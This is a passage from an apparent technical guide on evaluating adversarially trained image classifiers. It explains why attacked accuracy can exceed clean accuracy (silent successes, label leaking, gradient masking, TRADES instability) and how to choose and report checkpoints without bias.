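Suppose a three-step PGD attack runs on five pictures and returns each one as it stands after the last step. The table shows the network's prediction for each picture at each stage.

| True class | Unaltered | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 (returned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | Frog | Frog | Frog | Frog |
| Truck | Truck | Truck | Truck | Truck |
| Ship | Ship | Ship | Plane | Ship |
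| Cat | Dog | Dog | Cat | Cat |
| Deer | Horse | Horse | Horse | Horse |

In an example with five pictures, clean accuracy is 60% and measured robust accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is higher because the attack changed the network's answer for a picture of a cat from wrong to right, and all the answers that were right before the attack were still right at the end. Counting only the pictures that the network classifies correctly both before and after the attack lowers robust accuracy to 60%. Also checking the pictures at each intermediate step lowers it to 40%, because the network misclassified a picture of a ship at step 2 but classified it correctly at the end.

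An attack can raise the loss and still turn a wrong prediction into a correct one, because a higher loss does not always mean an error. For example, an attack on an image of a cat can lower the probability of "cat", which raises the loss, yet make "cat" the most likely class if the remaining probability is spread thinly over the wrong classes.

Returning the last picture used to be common. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last picture even when an earlier one had fooled the network. They call this a silent success and recommend wrapping the attack in a function that keeps the best picture found. Silent successes affected 23% of the pictures tested on one defence with a deliberately noisy loss, and 33% on another that applies random transformations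 to its input.

In tests on an ordinary adversarially trained network, PGD converged smoothly and produced no silent successes, so the fault probably adds little to the curves of a healthy run. It matters more when the loss surface becomes irregular, which is also when researchers most need the curve to be accurate.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported the best-known case of attacked accuracy above clean accuracy in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, a large image classifier of the time, twice on ImageNet, attacking half of each batch. One run used FGSM, and the other used a single step towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, an attack that never uses the true label. The table gives accuracy on 50,000 validation images, with each network tested against the attack it was trained on.

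| Attack | Clean (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) | 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 88.7 | 87.0 |
| Step to least likely class | 77.3 | 72.8 | 73.1 | 73.4 | 72.0 |

At 8/255, FGSM accuracy is 12.1 points above clean accuracy. The network misclassified 23.4% of the unaltered images, so the attack must have corrected at least half of those errors.

Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM computes its pattern from the true label by a simple, predictable rule, so a network trained on these patterns can learn to infer the label from them. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the attacked image made with the true label but misclassifies the one made without it.

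*Label Leaking in Adversarial Training*, a blog post by jackhaha363, sketches how the label gets into the pattern. The gradient of the cross-entropy depends on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label, multiplied by the slopes of the network's scores. Images of the same class produce similar activations and therefore similar slopes, so their gradient signs look alike. In the post's MNIST experiment, a linear classifier fitted only to the gradient signs of an untrained network recovered the digit about 96% of the time. (The post gives 96% as the error, evidently a slip.) The post also reports that a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM reached 92.12% clean accuracy and 94.81% under FGSM. These experiments are informal, but they make the mechanism easy to believe.

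Labels can leak without the curves crossing. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network of Goodfellow and colleagues and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at the perturbation limit where leaking was worst. Nobody had noticed the leaking because the attack still caused more errors than it corrected.

The absence of leaking also doesn't show that a network is robust. In the table, the network trained on least-likely-class steps has a normal-looking gap, with 73.4% accuracy at 8/255, but a network trained this way fell to 3.0% under an iterative version of the same attack.

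Kurakin and colleagues recommend attacking the network's predicted label instead of the true one. The two labels differ only for images the network gets wrong, so the attack changes only for those images, which are the ones that push attacked accuracy above clean accuracy. They also found that label leaking vanished under iterative attacks, presumably because those produce more varied patterns. PGD is iterative, so label leaking is an unlikely explanation if a PGD curve rises above the clean curve.

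### Overfitting to the training attack

FGSM accuracy can also rise above clean accuracy when single-step training collapses. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe this as overfitting to the weaker attack rather than to the training images, because accuracy under that attack jumps on both training and test images. Accuracy can be high at that point even under a short multi-step attack, as it was under PGD-3 in Pan's run.

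A smaller FGSM step helps to identify the problem. When the step shrinks from 8 levels to 4 or 2, accuracy rises in a healthy network but falls in a collapsed one, where small perturbations cause more errors than full-sized ones.

The FGSM row in the ImageNet table shows a mild form of the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 86.2% to 88.7% as the perturbation grows from 2 to 8 levels. Label leaking and catastrophic overfitting may well be overlapping descriptions of one failure, in which the network learns to recognise the output of a predictable attack. In both cases, the remedy for someone reading a log is to ignore the FGSM curve and run PGD-10.

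### Mismatched measurements

Sometimes the attack works, but the curves cross because they measure different things. If a program tests clean accuracy on 1,000 validation images and robust accuracy on the test set, the proof that robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy no longer applies. Sampling noise of a point or two can reverse the order only when the curves are already close. Random crops and flips can have a larger effect, because they lower accuracy on whichever curve includes them.

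Measuring one curve in training mode and the other in evaluation mode compares two different functions. For example, if the batch normalisation statistics are stale, clean accuracy can drop to chance in evaluation mode while accuracy under attack looks normal in training mode.

The denominators can differ too. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) attacks only images that the network classifies correctly when unaltered. This restriction is sensible for studying how attacks proceed, but the resulting accuracy is a share of those images rather than of all images. Suppose clean accuracy is 84% and the network still classifies 72% of all images correctly under attack. As a share of the images it originally got right, that is $72/84$, or 85.7%, which is above the clean curve. This happens whenever robust accuracy over all images exceeds the square of clean accuracy, here 70.6%.

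To distinguish all these mismatches from a faulty attack, one can load a single checkpoint, switch it to evaluation mode, and score a fixed set of images with and without the attack, saving the outcome for each image. If attacked accuracy is still higher, the attack is helping the network, and the images it corrects are the ones to examine.

### Unstable runs in TRADES

The crossings so far come mostly from single-step attacks or from mistakes in the code. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, which trains with a multi-step attack, sometimes produces networks whose robustness PGD overstates. Some runs become unstable at random. Their comparison of a regular run with an unstable one on CIFAR-100 shows how misleading the usual measurements can be. The last column of the table is the difference between the two robust accuracies.

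| Run | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | PGD-10 minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6 | 24.4 | 20.3 | 4.1 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 10.4 | 18.3 |

The unstable run scores better than the regular run on both metrics that researchers normally log at each epoch, but it is about half as robust. Its PGD-10 accuracy is also far below its clean accuracy, so these two curves don't show the problem.

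In unstable runs, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on the unaltered ones. FGSM-style label leaking can't explain this if the attacked accuracy is measured with the training attack, as it usually is, because the attack inside TRADES doesn't use the label. It pushes the network's output as far as possible from its output on the unaltered image. When that output was wrong, moving away from it can produce the right answer. This could plausibly explain the crossing, especially on CIFAR-100, where adversarially trained networks get many images wrong.

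Li and colleagues found instability more often with lower values of $\beta$, smaller batches and higher learning rates, and more often on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. A lower $\beta$ gives less weight to the term that keeps the output steady under attack. Smaller batches and higher learning rates make the weight updates noisier. A researcher might choose any of these settings for ordinary reasons, such as lowering $\beta$ to gain clean accuracy, and then credit that choice for the rise in PGD-10 accuracy that follows. Because the same settings can produce both stable and unstable runs, a few stable runs are again weak evidence that the settings are stable.

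The most useful warning was FOSC, which is near zero when an attack has converged. It spiked in unstable runs, in one case at epoch 102. A large FOSC requires a sizeable gradient, so the spikes suggest that the loss around the images had become too rugged for the attack to converge, not that the gradient had vanished. Li and colleagues conclude that the cause is gradient masking. Logging FOSC requires computing one more gradient per attacked image, at the attack's final point, and the added compute is negligible for 1,000 images.

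Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, one of them at epoch 142, whereas catastrophic overfitting rarely reverses. Because an unstable run can recover, a single AutoAttack test at the end of training can miss an unstable period in the middle.

Prompted by the recoveries, Li and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the training inputs whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold, hoping to move the network out of the unstable state. They also suggest changing the settings or retraining. Weight perturbation, one of the better remedies for robust overfitting, did not solve the problem. Replacing the attack inside TRADES with PGD-10 removed the instability, which is good evidence that the inner attack helps cause it.

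This is compatible with the finding by Dong and colleagues that TRADES was more stable than PGD training when the labels were random. They measured how abruptly the gradient changes as the weights change, while FOSC concerns the gradient with respect to the image, so TRADES can be steadier in one respect and less steady in the other.

The finding has had little independent testing. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature on robustness testing, repeats it along with the proposed remedy, and rates the wider problem of gradient masking as "still evolving". It summarizes the experiments rather than replicating them, so estimates of how often TRADES becomes unstable still depend on the original results. It is more certain that a few AutoAttack tests during a run are worth the compute, because without them a paper could report a robust accuracy twice the real one.

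### Crossings between attacks

An attack that should be weaker can also lower accuracy more than a stronger one on the same checkpoint. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists several such reversals as signs that an attack can't rely on the network's gradients.

A white-box attack can use the network's gradients as well as everything available to a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs. A well-run white-box attack should therefore leave accuracy lower. If the black-box attack leaves it lower instead, the gradients are probably pointing the white-box attack in the wrong direction. A few extra errors on individual images don't count as a reversal, because even a weaker attack can find some that PGD misses, as Uesato and colleagues' gradient-free method did.

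An attack with many steps should likewise be stronger than one with a single step, and accuracy under PGD-50 should be no higher than under PGD-10. If both start from the same point and use the same step size, the first ten steps of PGD-50 are exactly PGD-10. A program that counts an image as broken once any step has fooled the network can never report higher accuracy after 50 steps than after 10. If the log shows clearly higher accuracy under PGD-50, either the program checks only the image from the last step or the two attacks differ in something besides their length. In the first case, the later steps are undoing the work of the earlier ones.

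Accuracy should also fall as the perturbation limit grows and reach zero when there is no limit, since the attacker can then replace the image with one from another class. Random sampling inside the limit shouldn't find errors where a gradient attack finds none.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds the check that switching from a reasonable single-step attack to a stronger one should not cause a large drop in accuracy. The networks that showed signs of masking included two trained against single-step attacks at 16/255. What counts as "large" is a matter of judgement, but the CIFAR-100 runs above give a rough idea of scale. Accuracy dropped by 4 points from PGD-10 to AutoAttack in the regular run and by 18 points in the unstable one.

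SABRE, a defence that cleans its input before classifying it, had several of these problems at once. Carlini (2024) points out in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that its published accuracy on a speech dataset was higher under attack (91.21% with FGSM and 95.68% with PGD-20) than without one (83.57%). Correcting one line of the evaluation code reduced SABRE's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

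These checks are now fairly routine. *Your Classifier Can Do More*, a 2025 paper on models that both classify and generate images, tests whether robustness falls as the perturbation limit grows, whether iterative attacks beat single-step ones, and whether averaging the gradient over random draws strengthens PGD. RobustBench flags a model when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduces its accuracy more than AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks do.

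Passing all these checks is weaker evidence than it seems. Pintor and colleagues note that evaluations can overstate robustness even when researchers follow the guidelines, and that the RobustBench flag depends on a black-box attack that takes a lot of computation and may fail. They prefer to inspect the attack directly, for instance by removing the perturbation limit and checking whether it then succeeds. On six published robust models, this unlimited attack failed on two to ten of the ten images tested, depending on the model. They call the evaluations of these models unreliable, which seems too strong. An attack that gets stuck far from the image is defective, but it may still have found most of the errors within 8/255.

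A smooth attack does not prove that a network is robust either. Durgule recorded every step of PGD-20 against small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of grayscale clothing images. The rise in loss and the agreement between successive gradients looked similar in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. The step at which the attack first fooled the network distinguished them more clearly. This result comes from one small architecture on an easy dataset, so it may not generalize, but the first-failure step is simple to log and also catches silent successes.

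### Harmless crossings

Robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy cross in many normal runs. Early on, the printed training accuracy is often the lower of the two because of the logging artefacts described earlier. Later, the network fits its training images more closely and the training curve moves above the test curve. This is consistent with the proof because the two curves come from different images. The crossing marks roughly when the gap between training and test accuracy becomes visible. It would usually come earlier if training accuracy were measured on a fixed sample of training images in evaluation mode.

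Robust training accuracy can exceed clean test accuracy if the run is long enough for the network to memorise most of its training images. The network does resist the attack on those images, so the crossing is not caused by a fault in the attack. Whether the run is overfitting depends on whether the robust test curve is falling or merely flat.

The table lists the crossings that a log is most likely to show.

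| Crossing | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy | Label leaking or catastrophic overfitting | Run PGD-10, and FGSM with smaller steps |
| PGD accuracy above clean accuracy | Attack returns its last picture, or the measurements differ | Score the same images in evaluation mode and keep the worst picture found |
| Attacked training accuracy above clean training accuracy in TRADES | Training attack no longer converges | Log FOSC and run AutoAttack on that checkpoint |
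| Higher accuracy after more attack steps | Gradient masking, or attack returns its last picture | Record the first step that fools the network, then try a margin loss |
| Black-box attack leaves lower accuracy than white-box attack | Gradient masking | Run AutoAttack and an attack adapted to the model |
| Robust training accuracy above robust test accuracy | Ordinary training-test gap | See whether robust test accuracy is falling |

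## Choosing a checkpoint

A 200-epoch run can produce 200 checkpoints, and the researcher usually keeps one. Let $C_t$ be the clean accuracy of the checkpoint from epoch $t$ and $R_t$ its robust accuracy under a named attack, both measured on the same held-out images. Clean accuracy often rises late in training while robust accuracy falls, so choosing the checkpoint with the highest $C_t$ can give a different network from choosing the one with the highest $R_t$.

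### Selection rules

| Rule | Checkpoint kept |
|---|---|
| Last epoch | $t = T$, where $T$ is the length of the run |
| Highest clean accuracy | The $t$ with the largest $C_t$ |
| Highest robust accuracy | The $t$ with the largest $R_t$ |
| Weighted mean | The $t$ with the largest $wC_t + (1-w)R_t$ |
| Harmonic mean | The $t$ with the largest $2C_tR_t/(C_t+R_t)$ |
| Clean floor | The $t$ with the largest $R_t$ among those with $C_t \ge c$ |
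| Pareto set | Every $t$ that no other checkpoint matches on both accuracies and beats on at least one |

Keeping the last epoch involves no selection, which is why *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), a study of software that detects intrusions from records of computer activity, uses it as the main rule. The study also shows how badly an unsuitable metric can distort a comparison, in this case between ten networks with a graph-based component and ten with a simpler linear one. When the lowest validation loss on harmless activity decided the checkpoint, the graph-based networks had a large lead. With the final checkpoints, the two groups were close, with the linear networks slightly ahead on average. The loss rule had kept the first checkpoint for six of the ten linear networks, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results. In adversarial training, the drawback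 of the last epoch is that robust accuracy has often been falling for a long time by then.

Choosing by clean accuracy is the worst of these rules. It favours late checkpoints during robust overfitting, and in single-step training it can select a network whose robust accuracy has collapsed, because clean accuracy rises during the collapse.

Pang and colleagues choose checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy, as do Pan and Yao. This rule is only as reliable as the attack, and it would have favoured the unstable TRADES run that scored well under PGD-10 but had half the usual AutoAttack accuracy. It also does not account for clean accuracy.

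A weighted mean of clean and robust accuracy gives each checkpoint a single score. If clean accuracy has weight $w$ and robust accuracy has weight $1-w$, one point of clean accuracy counts as much as $w/(1-w)$ points of robust accuracy. The right weight depends on how likely attacks are and how much harm they would do, which can't be read from the curves.

With a harmonic mean, the relative weight of clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$ depends on their values. One extra point of clean accuracy raises the mean about as much as $(R/C)^2$ extra points of robust accuracy, which is 0.32 points when $C$ is 80% and $R$ is 45%. The harmonic mean therefore gives more weight to whichever accuracy is lower. It is zero for a network with no robustness, however high its clean accuracy, while an equal-weight mean would give such a network about 45 if its clean accuracy were about 90%.

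A minimum clean accuracy, or floor, is easier to justify to someone who has to use the network. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) uses one to choose hyperparameters for a regularisation method. The regularised network must keep at least 90% of the unregularised network's clean accuracy and do better than it on distorted images. The same rule works for checkpoints. If ordinary training reaches 95% on CIFAR-10, the floor is 85.5%, which is demanding for adversarial training. The rule would also exclude a checkpoint with 85.4% clean accuracy, even if it were far more robust than the others.

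The Pareto set removes checkpoints that are worse than another on every measure that matters, but it leaves the final choice open. Pan and Yao apply the idea to whole training methods, comparing them on AutoAttack accuracy and training time, and only five of their 21 methods remain on CIFAR-10. When many checkpoints come from one run, some will enter the set by luck, so the set is better for shortlisting than for making the final choice.

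### Two optimisers and a change of rank

The Muon study by Yan and colleagues reports the best and last checkpoints of each run, so it is a good example for applying these rules. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it has roughly the same strength in every direction. The networks below are ResNet-18s trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit. The best checkpoint is the one with the highest robust accuracy on a small validation subset, and all scores come from the full test set.

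Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all three threat models: $\ell_\infty$ with a limit of 8/255, $\ell_2$ with a limit of 0.5, and $\ell_1$ with a limit of 12 on the sum of all the changes. The last two columns are computed from the clean and $\ell_\infty$ accuracies.

| Optimiser, checkpoint | Clean (%) | Robust, $\ell_\infty$ (%) | Union (%) | Equal-weight mean | Harmonic mean |
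|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best | 78.60 | 45.81 | 8.05 | 62.21 | 57.88 |
| SGD, last | 82.37 | 41.73 | 5.79 | 62.05 | 55.40 |
| Muon, best | 78.04 | 43.86 | 10.16 | 60.95 | 56.16 |
| Muon, last | 85.74 | 43.68 | 6.00 | 64.71 | 57.88 |

With SGD, the last checkpoint has 3.8 points more clean accuracy than the best checkpoint, which comes earlier, but 4.1 points less robust accuracy. The equal-weight mean is nearly the same for both, while the harmonic mean is 2.5 points higher for the earlier one. Someone who cares about accuracy under attack would keep the earlier checkpoint.

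With Muon, the last checkpoint has 7.7 points more clean accuracy and 0.18 points less robust accuracy than the checkpoint chosen by robust accuracy alone. The robust loss may not be real, since it is less than one paired standard error if 10% of the test images changed outcome between the two checkpoints. A weighted mean of clean and robust accuracy is higher for the last checkpoint as long as clean accuracy gets more than about 2% of the weight.

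The choice of checkpoint also affects which optimiser looks more robust. At the best checkpoint, SGD leads Muon by 1.95 points in robust accuracy and is also ahead in clean accuracy. At the last checkpoint, Muon leads in both, again by 1.95 points in robust accuracy. The Pareto set of the four networks for clean and robust accuracy therefore contains SGD's best checkpoint and Muon's last, which have equal harmonic means of the two accuracies.

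How little Muon's robustness changes depends on the attack. Under PGD-100 it falls from 47.03% to 45.12%, a loss of 1.9 points that is unlikely to be sampling noise. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a margin loss, it goes from 45.66% to 45.78%. The optimisers change places under both attacks, so that result is more secure. (It is not quite clear which attack produced the $\ell_\infty$ column. Yan and colleagues name the self-adjusting version of PGD as their default, but they give their main figures for a larger network elsewhere as AutoAttack scores.)

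The earlier Muon checkpoint has higher union accuracy, 10.16% against 6.00% for the later one. The standard error of that difference is at most 0.4 points, which it would reach if no image survived the attacks at both checkpoints. The whole drop comes from $\ell_1$ attacks, which neither network had trained against. If such attacks matter, the earlier network is better, but 10% is still poor. No selection rule could have made up for leaving $\ell_1$ attacks out of training. Training with Muon on both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks gave 39.27% union accuracy at the best checkpoint and 37.83% at the last.

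A third metric can matter even when training covers every threat of interest. In one of the Muon runs on both kinds of attack, with a Wide ResNet-34-20, $\ell_1$ accuracy fell from 47.68% at the best checkpoint to 11.10% at the last, and union accuracy fell to 11.10% with it. Clean and $\ell_\infty$ accuracy alone would make the last checkpoint look like a good trade, because clean accuracy rose from 76.41% to 86.51% while $\ell_\infty$ accuracy fell only from 39.99% to 37.87%.

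When training against several threat models, Yan and colleagues recommend choosing the checkpoint by union accuracy on validation images. They point out that this adds no computation to training. Each validation test requires a separate attack for each threat model, which is practical on 1,000 images.

### Selection on test data

The checkpoint that scores highest on the test images owes its score partly to luck with those images, so the score overstates how well the network will do on new ones. *Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024), which adapts an image generator to work as a robust classifier, chose its checkpoint this way. It saved one every 100 training steps, found that test accuracy peaked at around step 200, and used that checkpoint in later experiments. The bias is probably small with so few candidates, but a rival method whose checkpoint was not chosen this way would be at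 a disadvantage.

Choosing a checkpoint on held-out training images can give nearly the same robust accuracy as choosing it on the test images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a ResNet-18 checkpoint. It had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on those images. A thousand images are too few to reliably tell apart two epochs whose accuracies differ by half a point, but choosing the worse of the two does little harm.

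A validation set does not help if it is too small or measures the wrong thing. In several of Yan and colleagues' runs, the "best" checkpoint did worse on the test set than the last one. The clearest case is a large vision transformer trained with SGD on $\ell_1$ attacks. Its chosen checkpoint had 24.68% clean and 9.22% $\ell_\infty$ accuracy, while the last had 40.60% and 13.48%. Sampling noise on 1,000 images would rarely cause an error this large, so the validation subset may have been much smaller, or the validation attack may have differed from the one used in the final evaluation. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may introduce selection bias.

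### The re-evaluation of TRADES

Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES in 2019, and its 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 looked like a substantial improvement on PGD training. Rice and colleagues showed how much of this improvement depended on the checkpoint. They ran the public TRADES code to the end of a longer schedule, then evaluated plain PGD training at its best checkpoint, using Zhang and colleagues' Wide ResNet architecture and 20-step attack. The accuracies below are converted from error rates.

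| Network | Robust accuracy, original attack (%) | Robust accuracy, Rice and colleagues' attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, as published | 56.6 | – |
| TRADES, reproduced, best checkpoint | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| PGD training, best checkpoint | 57.7 | 56.8 |

PGD training did slightly better than TRADES when both used early stopping. At the end of training, TRADES was ahead, with 49.4% against 48.6% for PGD training. So the ranking of these two methods, like that of SGD and Muon, depends on which checkpoint the comparison uses.

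Rice and colleagues' own version of PGD was slightly more effective and lowered both scores by 0.9 points, nearly as much as PGD training's 1.1-point lead over the published TRADES result. A reader might compare their 56.8% with the published 56.6% from the two abstracts, but this would mix two attacks and make the methods look almost equal. Rice and colleagues measured the 0.9-point drop for TRADES on the reproduced network because they had no score for the published one under their attack.

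Both best checkpoints were chosen using test data. This inflates the two scores by similar amounts, so it probably affects the comparison much less than the individual scores.

The methods differed in more than early stopping. Pang and colleagues pointed out that the TRADES code already stopped one epoch after its first learning-rate cut, and that Rice and colleagues' PGD training was much more robust than Mądry and colleagues' original version even at the end of the run. Rice and colleagues had used stronger weight decay, a different random start for the attack and a different batch normalisation mode. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, such differences in settings changed robust accuracy by about 5 points. When they retrained TRADES with better settings, it set a new record on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

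TRADES also has a small lead in later results. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) compares it with early-stopped PGD training under AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks. TRADES has higher robust accuracy on a ResNet-18 (48.90% to 47.43%) and a Wide ResNet-34-10 (53.08% to 51.77%), and the methods tie on the older VGG-16. Early stopping therefore accounted for most of the apparent progress, as the re-evaluation found, but the re-evaluation did not show that TRADES adds nothing.

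At the time, methods often differed in when they stopped training. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 methods, and only TRADES and the PGD training of Rice and colleagues stopped early. Copying scores from those papers into one table therefore meant comparing early checkpoints with final ones.

### The bias from taking a maximum

The luck in a winning score can be estimated. Suppose that ten epochs all have the same true robust accuracy $A$, and that the researcher scores them on the same $n$ images. The score of epoch $t$ is

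$$S_t = A + g + e_t,$$

where $g$ reflects how easy these images happen to be for all ten networks, and $e_t$ is the luck of one epoch. Let $q$ be the share of images whose outcome changes between any two epochs. As in the paired comparison of two epochs, the difference between two scores has variance $q/n$. The shared term $g$ cancels in that difference, so each $e_t$ contributes half the variance and has standard deviation $\sqrt{q/(2n)}$.

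The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected inflation of the winning score is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_t S_t\big] - A \approx 1.54\sqrt{\frac{q}{2n}} .$$

If 10% of images change outcome, the inflation is 1.1 points on 1,000 images and 0.3 points on 10,000. The table lists the inflation for other numbers of epochs.

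| Equally good epochs | Inflation on 1,000 images (points) | Inflation on 10,000 images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Going from ten candidates to a hundred adds less than a point of inflation, because the largest of many random draws grows slowly with the number of draws. Scoring every epoch on the same images also keeps the inflation down. If each of the ten epochs had its own random sample of 1,000 images, the inflation at 50% accuracy would be about 2.4 points.

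The calculation assumes that all epochs are equally good, that the same share of images changes outcome between every pair, and that the random error in each epoch's measured accuracy is independent and roughly normal. In a real run, neighbouring epochs resemble each other, so a hundred epochs behave like a smaller number of independent candidates. Some epochs may also be clearly worse, which leaves fewer with a chance of being selected. Both effects reduce the bias. The bias grows if more images change outcome, and is 1.4 times as large when 20% do.

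A separate test set removes the bias because its images weren't used to choose the checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint's expected test score equals its true accuracy, even if luck raised its validation score. This holds only if the researcher doesn't choose again after seeing the test score.

Even when its score is unbiased, the chosen checkpoint may not be the most robust one. Suppose one epoch's true robust accuracy is 1 point higher than another's, and the two epochs differ in outcome on 10% of images. On 1,000 images, the paired standard error is about 1 point, so the worse epoch scores higher about 16% of the time. The average loss in robust accuracy is only 0.16 points, which helps explain why such a small validation set worked so well for Rice and colleagues. The checkpoint they chose on the test set scored 0.2 points higher than the one they chose on the validation set, and choosing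 on the test set could have inflated its score by that much.

### Objections to keeping the best checkpoint

One objection to early stopping is that it can hide a flaw in the training method. Yan and colleagues' other networks provide two examples. In the table, SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser closely related to the weight perturbation described earlier. All four networks were trained under the 8/255 limit, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

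| Network | Optimiser | Best checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | SGD | 80.02, 44.11 | 82.50, 37.23 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | AdamW | 69.92, 42.47 | 72.39, 41.38 |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | Muon | 60.66, 30.36 | 66.26, 19.93 |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | SAM | 51.70, 28.08 | 51.88, 28.52 |

On the Wide ResNet, SGD is more robust than AdamW at the best checkpoint but 4 points less robust at the last. On the vision transformer, Muon is 2.3 points more robust than SAM at the best checkpoint but 8.6 points less robust at the last. Results from only the best checkpoints would not show that Muon loses a third of its robustness if training continues.

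This matters less to someone who only wants a network to use, because the early checkpoint is as robust as its test score indicates, whatever would have happened later in training. It matters more to someone who plans to fine-tune the network or to use the method on another dataset, where the peak may come at a different epoch. Reporting both checkpoints answers the objection. It also helps to state how many epochs robust accuracy stayed within a point of its peak, because a narrow peak is easy to miss.

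Comparing best-checkpoint scores can also favor an erratic training method. If two methods both average 53% robust accuracy over 50 late epochs, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 4.3 points, their highest scores would be about 54% and 63%, by the same calculation as before. The larger standard deviation is close to that of Rice and colleagues' jagged run with 500,000 extra images.

The higher score could come from sampling error or from a more robust network. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about half a point, so swings of 4 points must come mostly from changes in the network. The best checkpoint from that run is probably much more robust than its neighbours, and it is fine to keep it. But another run might not produce one as good, so its score is not enough to assess the method. For that, researchers should use validation images to choose a checkpoint in each of several runs, then report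 the mean and spread of the test scores.

*Where the Numbers Come From* checks for this kind of luck by choosing each run's epoch from the average score of the other 39 runs. An earlier epoch keeps its advantage under this check if it is generally better, but not if the score peaked there in only one run.

### Whether averaged weights make the choice unnecessary

Choosing a checkpoint carefully would matter less if stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages weights saved over many epochs, gave a network at least as good as the best checkpoint. The 2023 study of optimisation trajectories compares SWA with early stopping. The scores are AutoAttack accuracies under the $\ell_\infty$ limit for a ResNet-18. The last column shows the study's own method, WOT, in the version that treats each block of layers separately.

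| Dataset | Early stopping (%) | SWA (%) | WOT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.43 | 48.61 | 48.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.69 | 23.90 | 25.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 14.39 | 17.94 | 18.77 |
| SVHN | 45.72 | 40.24 | 51.83 |

Averaging beats early stopping on three datasets, though only narrowly on CIFAR-100, and is 5.5 points worse on SVHN. Robust accuracy also began to fall unusually early on SVHN in Rice and colleagues' runs. An average that includes many later checkpoints would therefore contain many overfitted weights, which may explain the poor result. Averaging also lowered the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES on a Wide ResNet-34-10, from 53.08% to 51.43%. So averaging can raise peak robust accuracy, but it still requires choosing which epochs to include and when to stop.

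WOT makes that decision with held-out data. It saves the weights every 400 batches and records the changes $\Delta w^1, \dots, \Delta w^k$ between successive saves, with $k = 4$ by default. It then builds a new network from the starting weights $w$,

$$\tilde w = w + \alpha_1\Delta w^1 + \dots + \alpha_k\Delta w^k, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1,$$

and adjusts the coefficients $\alpha_i$ to lower the loss on attacked held-out images. Training continues from the refined weights.

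Choosing one saved checkpoint is a special case of WOT. If the first two coefficients are 1 and the others are 0, the result is the network at the second save. WOT can also keep part of a change, and its block-by-block version can keep a change in some layers and reject it in others. This flexibility raised accuracy 1.5 to 6.1 points above early stopping, depending on the dataset.

WOT fits its coefficients to the held-out images, so accuracy on those images is no longer an unbiased measure. It uses 1,000 images on CIFAR-10, 2,000 on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and 10,000 on Tiny-ImageNet. Choosing between WOT checkpoints would require another set of images that was not used to fit either the weights or the coefficients.

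### A procedure

For CIFAR-10, the following procedure avoids most of these problems at moderate cost.

1. Before training, write down the threat model, the attack that will decide the choice, and the selection rule. Set aside two groups of 1,000 training images.
2. After every epoch, measure clean and PGD-10 accuracy on the first group.
3. Save about five candidates: the checkpoints with the highest PGD-10 accuracy for the raw and the averaged weights, one from soon after each cut in the learning rate, and the last.
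4. Score the candidates on the second group, using AutoAttack if possible and otherwise PGD-50 with a margin loss. Measure clean accuracy on the same images.
5. Apply the rule and choose one checkpoint.
6. Run AutoAttack on the test set once for the chosen checkpoint and once for the last, and don't change the choice afterwards.
7. Repeat the procedure with other seeds, and use the same rule for every method in the comparison.

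The second group of images matters because the candidates from step 3 scored well on the first group partly by luck. If half the images survive the attack, running AutoAttack on all five candidates takes about as much compute as nine epochs of PGD-10 training, or less than 5% of a 200-epoch run. Running PGD-50 on all five takes about as much as half an epoch.

A reasonable rule is to keep the checkpoint with the highest clean accuracy among those whose robust accuracy is within a small tolerance $s$ of the highest:

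$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; C_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_t \ge \max_u R_u - s .$$

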